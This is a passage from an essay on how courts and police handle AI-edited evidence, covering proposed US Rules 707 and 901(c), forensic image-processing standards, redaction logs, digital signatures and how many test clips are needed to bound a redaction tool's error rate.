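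The committee responded with a note saying that the rule is not meant to encourage this, and with the new presumption that an expert is necessary. That answers only part of the objection, because the expert has to persuade the judge, perhaps by affidavit, but need not appear before the jury. The committee considered requiring an expert at trial too, but that would have made Rule 707 little more than a repeat of Rule 702. The note instead suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

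The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, complained that "machine-generated" covered "every type of machine imaginable", including many that ordinary witnesses routinely use to lay a foundation for evidence. The committee accepted the point and narrowed the rule to AI. The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The rule would be redundant if Rule 702 already applied to AI output offered without an expert, but it is unclear whether it does. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule on the ground that AI output often works like expert testimony.

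Another objection is that Rule 702 was written for human experts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard testimony in January that it should write standards for machines instead of making every judge translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". Capra replies that the same AI tool would then face one test when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did.

He adds that judges are already coping, citing *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York trust dispute. An expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a damages calculation but could not remember the prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. The judge tried Copilot on the problem, got a different figure each time, and found no evidence that it was reliable. A detective who could not produce the prompts behind a case summary would be in the same position.

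### Four police exhibits

No court has applied either version of the rule, so the answers below are interpretations of the text. They assume that a prosecutor offers the exhibit without an expert.

| Exhibit | Would a person need to be an expert to say the same thing? | Would the May 2026 draft apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Body-camera clip with faces blurred by AI | Usually not | Probably not |
| Face sharpened by AI | Yes | Yes |
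| AI transcript of a recording | Not for clear speech in English, but yes for a translation | Sometimes |
| AI-drafted police report | Rarely | Rarely |

A face detector easily fits the definition of AI because it predicts which parts of a picture are faces. But a clip blurred with one gives the jury no new conclusion. A clerk with no special expertise could blur three bystanders by hand and testify to having done so, and the automatic tool produces the same kind of exhibit.

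A tool that only removes content is therefore likely to fall outside the rule, however many mistakes it makes. This is defensible up to a point, because jurors don't have to trust a blur the way they have to trust a face drawn by software. But a badly placed mask can also mislead them, and a judge would then turn to Rules 1003 and 403, which don't require the prosecutor to produce an error rate.

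The answer could change if the tool did more than remove material. Some software replaces a face with an artificial one or fills the gap with a predicted background, and a defence lawyer could fairly say that this adds content. An expert might also be needed if the two sides disagreed about whether exporting the file had altered anything outside the masked areas.

**The sharpened face.** This is the clearest case for Rule 707. A detective who offered the picture as a better view of the suspect would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the software reliably produced it. The committee's note lists what the judge should consider, and an AI face restorer would struggle with most of it:

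- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the tool in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce the output
- whether people independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the other side has access to it
- whether the other side has learned enough about how it works

Under the note, the judge should usually keep the evidence out if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. A party could overcome this with expert testimony on how the model was trained and studies showing a low error rate. Few makers of face-restoration tools could meet this standard today, though it is less strict than the "glass box" standard that Garrett and Rudin want.

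Rule 707 would cover only evidence, so it would not apply to a sharpened image of a face that police used only as a lead, or one that the prosecutor presented as an illustrative aid under Rule 107. The defence in *Puloka* called an expert, so in a federal court Rule 702 would have applied directly to a similar video.

The August draft might have applied to an older method such as bicubic enlargement, because the result is "machine-generated". The May draft is limited to AI, so it should not apply.

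A plain English transcript of a clear recording would probably fall outside Rule 707, because anyone who understands English can write down what they hear. Prosecutors also need the transcript less, since the jury can listen to the recording. The rule would probably cover an AI translation from Spanish, because a human translator needs special skill. It would probably also cover the output of software meant to recover words from noise or to identify a speaker by comparing voices. The hard cases are poor recordings where the program gives a definite sentence but a careful listener would have written "inaudible".

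The hearsay rules usually keep police reports from the jury. Even if a judge admitted part of one, most of it would describe what people said and did, which needs no expert testimony. The "six out of six" eye-test score in the Arizona report might be an exception. Many courts treat that test as scientific evidence, so Rule 707 could apply if the model had supplied the score and a prosecutor offered that sentence as evidence.

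### Whether to abolish Rule 901(b)(9)

Edward Imwinkelried argues for repealing Rule 901(b)(9), the authentication example that concerns accuracy. His argument starts from the fact that authenticity is easier to prove than reliability, so a party that describes AI output as the product of a "process or system" can hope to have its accuracy judged by the easier test for authenticity.

The committee's note to Rule 707 is meant to prevent this without repealing Rule 901(b)(9). Evidence that passes Rule 707 would also satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but passing Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough to admit AI output. Capra was reluctant to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because he thought it might still be useful for simple devices such as scales and blood-pressure machines.

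*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* tested that assumption against the nineteen federal opinions it collected.

| What the essay counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Type of case | 12 civil, 7 criminal |
| Court | 16 trial courts, 3 appeals courts |
| How the rule came up | The court named it as a suitable method in 10, the objecting party cited it in 8, and the party offering the evidence used it in 2 (the groups overlap) |
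| Outcome | Admissible or potentially admissible in 12, not in 7 |
| Other methods discussed | A witness with knowledge in 13, self-authentication in 5, distinctive characteristics in 4 |

Almost all the cases concerned data from phones, computers, GPS units and similar devices. None involved a scale or a blood-pressure machine, and only *Gogic* may have involved AI. In ten of the seventeen cases where the party offering the evidence had not relied on Rule 901(b)(9), the court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Lawyers would therefore lose little if the rule were removed.

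The sample has an obvious limit, which the essay acknowledges: a thousand uncontested blood-pressure readings would leave no trace in it.

The opinions also show judges confusing authenticity with accuracy, as Imwinkelried's argument would suggest. A federal judge in Mississippi refused to treat tracking data from a UPS truck as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

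Even so, the essay concludes that Rule 901(b)(9) should perhaps stay for now. The August version of Rule 707 could have replaced it as a check on the accuracy of digital evidence. The May version excludes evidence that doesn't involve AI, so repealing Rule 901(b)(9) might leave some of that evidence unchecked.

For police video the choice probably matters less, because a prosecutor can ignore Rule 901(b)(9) and authenticate the blurred clip through the officer instead.

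### The separate draft on deepfakes

Rule 707 deals with AI output that a party admits is AI output. The committee has a second draft, Rule 901(c), for items that the other side says generative AI has fabricated. It works in two steps:

1. The objecting party must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. Merely calling it a deepfake is not enough.
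2. The party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Today a witness who recognises the people in a video can usually get it to the jury, even after a credible challenge. Under Rule 901(c), such recognition would ordinarily not be enough. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, points out that the present rules assume judges and jurors can tell real media from synthetic, a concern the change would address.

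Shapiro asked how anyone could meet the first step if good fakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at circumstances, such as the device a file came from. Furman thought a defendant might meet it fairly easily, for example with a sworn statement that he is not the person in the video. If Furman is right, prosecutors would often have to meet the second step too. A police force that had hashed its body-camera footage at upload would be well placed to meet it.

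The draft would not apply to a video that a police force openly presents as blurred or sharpened, because nobody is passing it off as something else. It might apply if a prosecutor offered an AI-sharpened clip as the raw footage, because it covers items fabricated "in part". One committee member noted that generative AI can turn genuine content into something different.

The committee has held back because federal judges say they rarely see deepfake challenges. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 15 of the 931 who replied had faced one. Among the others, 82 per cent said they would want some initial showing before considering such a challenge, and a narrow majority favoured amending the rules.

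The count could miss the most convincing fakes, since people don't challenge recordings they believe are real. One surveyed judge described a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstruction for fabricating recordings that led to someone else's indictment. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, traces the episode to a confidential informant in Texas and cautions that nobody has established that AI made the recordings. Prosecutors dropped the case against the person indicted, and the court never ruled on the recordings' authenticity.

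The committee considered publishing Rule 901(c) in summer 2026, which would have allowed it to take effect in December 2028. Members disagreed about whether the rule was needed and sent it to the October conference along with Rule 707.

### State rules

States can write their own evidence rules without waiting for the federal committee, but Bellin reports that they have not reached a consensus on AI output offered by ordinary witnesses. Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers in civil cases to use reasonable diligence to check that their evidence is authentic, but it does not set a reliability test for a program's conclusions.

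The California and Utah laws on AI-assisted police reports do not set a standard for admitting AI-edited evidence either. If a prosecutor in Los Angeles offered an AI-sharpened image of a face today, the judge would first have to decide whether the state's ordinary rules for expert evidence applied to an image presented without an expert to explain it. If they did, the judge would assess the image under those rules.

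## Forensic standards: the records and error tests an edited exhibit needs

A judge reviewing an AI edit under *Daubert* can ask whether any standards control the method. Image examiners have long had written standards that cover record-keeping well. But the main American ones were written mostly for fixed formulas, and police forces have had to work out for themselves how to log and test a trained model.

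### What an examiner has to keep and record

SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* (15-M-002) contain the basic rules. Examiners may change an image if they preserve the original, edit a working copy and present the result as a processed image. They must also document the steps well enough for a comparably trained person to understand them and "extract comparable information" from the image.

The *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing* (E2825-21, 2021) from ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for many industries, has almost the same wording. Under E2825-21, the original "shall be preserved", but working on a copy is only recommended ("should").

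Neither document requires the second examiner to produce an identical file. If two analysts brighten a photograph in different programs and both read the same number plate, they have extracted comparable information.

Under SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis* (version 18-V-001-1.1, which version 2.0 replaced in December 2025), the analyst hashes the original video and the working copy and checks that the hashes match. The notes should record the settings and order of the steps, because sharpening a picture before removing noise gives a different result from sharpening it afterwards. A comparably trained colleague should then review the results independently. The defence expert in *Puloka* could produce no logs or export settings, so he would have fallen short of these rules even if he had used no AI.

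Version 1.1 was not meant for video that police process only to get an investigative lead. It therefore did not cover a face that a detective sharpens for a database search, even though such a search can lead to an arrest.

All of this depends on somebody having kept the original. Crime Scene Investigator Network's *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement*, a copy of older guidance that SWGDE still cites, is explicitly based on that assumption. Without the original, the second examiner can't repeat the steps, even with perfect notes.

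### Where trained models and redaction fit

| Document | Subject | Does it deal with trained models? | Does it deal with redaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWGDE 15-M-002 | Enhancing, restoring and compressing images | No | No |
| ASTM E2825-21 | The same | Not among its enhancement and restoration techniques | No, it falls outside the three categories |
| SWGDE 22-V-001-1.1 | Resizing images | Yes, with a warning | No |
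| SWGDE 18-M-001-2.3 | Redacting video and audio | Barely | Yes |
| SWGDE 20-V-001 | AI in video analysis | Yes, but without taking a position | It describes automated redaction |

SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2023) urges caution with machine-learning methods of enlarging a picture because it can be hard to identify what the software did and to repeat it accurately. This objection is narrower than the one that mattered most in *Puloka*, because a tool can produce the same wrong result every time.

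Two older passages are a bigger obstacle to AI restoration, although neither mentions it. ASTM defines restoration as undoing damage from a known cause, such as motion blur, and adds that it cannot replace information that is totally lost. SWGDE tells examiners to expect to be asked whether anyone has accurately modelled the damage. Face-restoration models are trained on damage that their developers simulated, so the examiner can't say how closely it resembles the damage to the picture in the case.

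Even a carefully documented exhibit can change when it is displayed in court. SWGDE points out that televisions and computers often resize a picture to fit the screen without recording the change. Some newer televisions and graphics cards do this with a trained model. An analyst could enlarge a frame by the bicubic method and log every setting, and the jurors could still see an AI-upscaled picture. SWGDE recommends preparing exhibits at a size that suits the court's screens.

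SWGDE offers little guidance on AI. In August 2026 its list of current documents had only one title about AI, *Artificial Intelligence Trends in Video Analysis*, from January 2021. That paper describes software that finds and hides faces and number plates, and expressly takes no position for or against using AI on evidence. SWGDE's redaction guidelines refer readers to the paper and strongly recommend testing automated tracking before using it, but don't explain how to test it.

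### The code in England and Wales

*Forensic science activities* (2025), version 2 of the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code for England and Wales, has been in force since 2 October 2025. It binds anyone who carries out the activities it regulates, including police officers and staff without "forensic" in their job titles. The Regulator can investigate, issue compliance notices and ask a court for an injunction.

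The regulated activities include recovering and processing CCTV footage (DIG 300) and specialist video work (DIG 301). Speech and audio analysis is also listed, but the code does not yet apply to it. Neither redaction nor AI has its own entry. Blurring a face is processing footage in the ordinary sense, but whether the code applies to a clerk who does it depends on how the code defines each activity. For some limited-scope CCTV work, forces can follow an alternative to full compliance.

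The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance on testing is broader than SWGDE's. In *Forensic science providers* (2024), the Regulator says it expects forces to validate every method they routinely use before applying it to live casework, "whether for intelligence or evidential use". A force that routinely sharpened faces for database searches would therefore need to validate that method.

In a set of slides titled *Using AI in forensic science*, Gary Pugh (2024), the Regulator at the time, asked "Can AI in forensic science be validated?" and whether practitioners were still in control. A frozen model doing a narrow task probably can be validated, because a tester can count its mistakes without knowing how it works. Validating a general chatbot is much harder because it can be put to thousands of tasks.

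Breaking the code does not automatically make evidence inadmissible. According to the CPS's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code*, prosecutors should not reject evidence for that reason alone, and the issue will often be how much weight it deserves.

### A log for one redacted clip

SWGDE's redaction guidelines include a sample worksheet with eight columns: the date, the original file name, the start and end times, the form of redaction, the filter, the information hidden and the new file name. In the example row, a black circle covers a victim's face for 90 seconds, or about 2,700 frames. The worksheet has no column for the program, its version or the circle's position in each frame. The guidelines suggest that practitioners consider computing hashes but don't require it.

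That may be enough when a person draws the circle and can describe doing so, but an automatic tool needs a fuller record. The log below, with invented entries, is for the ten-minute body-camera video from the first section, in which a clerk had to hide a child's face for 20 seconds.

| Field | Example entry | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | File name, and the hash from upload | Which file the editing started from |
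| Working copy | The same hash | That copying changed nothing |
| Instruction | "Hide the child's face", with the name of the prosecutor who asked | Who decided what to hide |
| Tool and model | Program 4.2.1, face detector 7, and a hash of the model file | Which test results apply |
| Settings | Threshold 0.35, mask 20 per cent larger than the box, solid black | Whether the tests used the same settings |
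| Seed and hardware | No random numbers used, plus the graphics card and driver | Whether a second run should match |
| Regions masked | A file giving the position and size of the mask in each of 600 frames | Exactly what the jury can't see |
| Human changes | Mask added in 12 frames, and removed from a poster in 45 | What the tool got wrong |
| Sound | None removed | Whether any speech is missing |
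| Earlier runs | One at threshold 0.5, output kept | Whether anyone chose between results |
| Redacted copy | File name, hash, frame rate, 18,000 frames | Which file the log describes |
| Comparison | Only compression differences outside the masks | That the other 17,400 frames show the same events |
| Reviewer | Name, 14:05 to 14:31, watched the whole exported copy | Whether there was time for a real check |

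The list of masked regions is the most useful field. Another examiner can use it to draw the same 600 masks on the original in any editing program and get the same redaction, even if the company that made the detector has closed. At about 40 characters a frame, the list takes up 24 kilobytes, far less than a photograph.

There is no such shortcut for a sharpened face, because an examiner needs the same model to repeat the process. Some companies run the model on their own servers, so a police force can't compute a hash of it and may not notice when it changes. In that case, the force needs a contract requiring the company to identify each version and keep the old ones.

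The log should include earlier runs, in case someone picked the most helpful result. California similarly requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report.

The sound entry should also name the method, because official advice conflicts. The Department of Justice's *Best Practices Video Redaction* lists modulating voices as an option for releasing records, but SWGDE warns against changing a voice's pitch. A force that modulates a witness's voice could expose someone whom the tone SWGDE recommends would have protected.

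The software can fill in every field except the reviewer's entry. The review's start and finish times make that entry harder to fake. For example, a reviewer who signs off a ten-minute video after three minutes did not watch all of it at normal speed.

### What a signature adds

A log is a text file that someone could rewrite later. A digital signature makes this much harder. The signer uses a private key, a long secret number, to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

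C2PA, a format that camera and software companies developed together, attaches signed statements to a picture or video. These can include which device recorded it, which program edited it and the hash of the file it came from. If a body camera signed its footage while recording, the signature would protect the footage in the hours before upload, which a hash taken at upload does not cover. The redaction tool could then sign the redacted copy and refer back to the original.

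Redaction normally invalidates the camera's signature because it changes the file. A camera could preserve most of the protection by signing short segments separately. A ten-minute video has 300 two-second segments, and the child's 20 seconds would overlap at most eleven of them. If the tool copied the other 289 without recompressing them, their signatures would remain valid, and the court would have to rely on the log only for those eleven.

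A valid signature shows who made the signed statements, not whether they are true. If the tool masked the wrong person or missed a face, the signature will still be valid. It also can't show that a scene was genuine, since a camera pointed at a screen will sign whatever is playing. The key or the camera may also be faulty. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture it had not taken.

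A missing signature doesn't suggest that a file is fake either, because many programs discard this data when they convert a video. Sometimes the police should remove it themselves, since the camera's serial number and location can identify people the redaction was meant to protect. The force can keep the full signed record and include only a reference to it in the released copy.

### Testing on known material

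SWGDE's 2025 guide to admissibility gives examiners little help when lawyers ask for the error rate of an enhancement. It lists three academic works in support of enhancement, but all three are about analysing images for signs of tampering, and none appears to measure how often an enhancement misleads.

To measure a redaction tool's errors, testers need footage in which they already know who appears and in which frames each person is recognisable. Volunteers can act out stops and arrests while the force's own cameras record them. They will be calmer than people in a real arrest, so the testers should add real footage that staff have redacted by hand and checked. The company that makes the tool shouldn't see the clips in advance, because it could tune the tool to them.

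Testers should process each clip as the force would in a case, including the human review, and examine the exported copy. They should count the people left exposed in any frame and, separately, the clips in which a mask covers something that matters, such as a hand or an object. A court would learn as little from a single combined figure as from Bedfordshire's 92 per cent.

The clips should cover the conditions in which detectors do worst. A reasonable design might combine six kinds of footage (people standing or running in daylight, indoors and under street lights) with four groups of people (adults and children with lighter and darker skin). Each of the 24 combinations needs enough clips to give its own result. Resch cites a December 2024 US Justice Department report that recommends checking forensic AI tools for demographic bias and documenting their training data.

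A sharpening tool should be tested as suggested for Puloka's video, by counting how often it changes the object in an actor's hand.

### How many clips are enough

Suppose a tool exposes a share *p* of the people it should hide. If the trials are independent, the chance that it hides everyone in a test of *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a test finds no exposures, the 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. At any higher *p*, such a result would be even less likely.

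The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. A limit of 1 per cent therefore needs about 300 clean trials, or 299 by the exact formula. After 30 clean trials, the error rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

If the test finds errors, it takes more trials to show the same limit.

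| Errors found | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Before they start, testers have to choose the number of trials and how many errors they will allow. Otherwise a company could keep extending the test and stop as soon as the results looked good.

A tool also needs an error rate far below the limit to pass reliably. One that exposes 1 person in 200, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is 74 per cent.

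Redaction software may fall far short of this standard before human review. The *RoboCap-10k* detector missed more than a fifth of faces at its strict setting. In that case, testers would be estimating the error rate rather than proving that it is tiny. If the software leaves 30 of 300 people exposed, the true rate is probably between 7 and 14 per cent. Courts can use that range, and police forces can use it to decide how much checking to pay for.

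The trials have to be independent, and 300 video frames of one face amount to roughly one trial. Fifty volunteers filmed in six conditions each make 300 clips, but a tool that fails on a volunteer once is more likely to fail on that person again. To adjust for this, statisticians divide the number of clips by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of clips per person and *r* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 6 and *r* = 0.5, the 300 clips count as about 86 independent trials, and a test with no errors gives an upper limit on the error rate of 3.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Testers who see no errors can't measure *r*, so it is safer to recruit more volunteers.

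Showing that the error rate is no more than 1 per cent in each of the 24 combinations would take about 7,200 clips. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent everywhere, about one combination in 20 would still pass by chance. A smaller test could set the limit at 5 per cent, which needs 60 clean clips for each combination, or 1,440 in all. If all 1,440 were clean, the upper limit on the overall error rate would be about 0.2 per cent, but only for footage with the same mix of conditions as the test.

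### After an update

Test results for version 7 of a model are weak evidence of how version 8 will perform. Developers usually retrain a detector to fix a known weakness, and this can make it worse at something else. Suppose the new version corrects eight of the old one's failures and introduces five new ones. It's better overall, but if all five involve people running at night, a police force may not want to use it on footage like that.

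Retesting takes little extra work because the testers have already marked up the clips. They should run the old and new versions of the software on the same clips, compare the failures one by one, and hold back some clips that no company has been scored on. Police forces need notice of each update and the right to delay it until the test is done.

A retest can also reveal a fault in the old version that may have affected finished cases. Under the code in England and Wales, forces need not redo completed work when the code changes, unless someone has reported a quality issue. A retest showing that the old detector regularly masked objects in people's hands should count as a quality issue. The force could then use the log to find every case in which it had used that version.

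### Open and closed models

Companies that sell forensic software tend to argue that AI is acceptable within limits. They say that redacting video by hand takes so long that police forces can't keep up, and that people miss faces when they are tired. They also say a trained examiner can correct a tool's mistakes. On this view, courts should judge the tested result, and the company can keep its model secret.

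Amped Software, an Italian company that sells video tools to police, has argued that AI can help analysts but should not enhance images meant as evidence. The distinction is sensible, and it also suits Amped, which sells conventional enhancement filters and would lose less than its competitors from a ban on AI enhancement. Companies that sell automatic redaction have an equally obvious interest in courts not asking to see their models.

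The opposing case goes back to Garrett and Rudin's argument for "glass box" systems. A defendant can't question a secret model about why it made a mistake, as they could a witness, and a company's own tests may leave out the conditions that matter in the case.

This argument often treats openness and interpretability as the same demand. Anyone can download and run an *open* model, whereas a person can follow how an *interpretable* model reached its result. A large face restorer can be completely open and still be impossible to interpret. If it were open, a defence expert could rerun it, test it on similar footage and keep a copy for an appeal ten years later, but the expert still wouldn't know why the model drew a smooth chin.

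For redaction, a rule that allowed only interpretable models would have major drawbacks and little benefit. The police have the original and the list of masks, so anyone allowed to see both can check every decision the tool made without knowing how the tool works. A closed detector with published error rates should be good enough. An open one is preferable if it performs as well, because the force can run it on its own computers without sending a victim's video to a company.

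When AI sharpens a face, there is nothing to check the new detail against, so the only evidence for it is the model and its tests. A court should refuse the result if the other side can't run the model. But access to the model should not be enough to admit the result, since an open model can invent a face as easily as a closed one.

### The cost to police and to defendants

The tests would take police very little time compared with the million hours a year the government hopes to save. If the 1,440 clips last 30 seconds each, they add up to 12 hours of footage. The Home Office's figure for redacting by hand is nine hours of work for each hour of footage. At that rate, one person would need about 108 hours to mark up the clips, and two people working separately would need 216 between them. Filming would add to that. A national body such as PoliceAI should run the test once and publish the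 results, since it would be wasteful for all 43 forces to run it separately. Forces should also make sure their contracts allow publication, because some software licences forbid customers from releasing test results.

Careful review costs more because someone has to watch every exported copy in full. A small force may not have a second trained analyst to check the first one's work. It would be reasonable to require less for a clip going to a journalist than for an exhibit in a murder trial, although a missed face can do as much harm in either case.

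A log helps a defendant only if the defendant or an expert can read it. In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), Anthony Ray Hinton was on death row after his lawyer, wrongly believing that the state would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert, hired a firearms witness he knew to be inadequate. The US Supreme Court held that the lawyer's failure to ask for more money fell below the standard the Constitution requires. Hinton left prison in 2015 after nearly 30 years.

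The CPS's view is that breaches of the code often affect how much weight evidence gets rather than whether it is admitted. This also does little to help a defendant who can't afford an expert, because the jury will give a flawed exhibit less weight only if someone explains the flaw. If the prosecution had to show the judge the log and the error rates before the jury saw the exhibit, the defendant would not have to pay someone to discover that they were missing.

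Lawyers can do some of this checking without an expert. SWGDE expects that the original, the processed version and the notes may all be open to the defence. A lawyer allowed to see the original of a redacted clip can play the two versions side by side to see what each mask covers. If a face has been sharpened, the same comparison shows only that one picture is clearer, and the lawyer needs an expert to explain why the added clarity isn't a reason to trust the picture.
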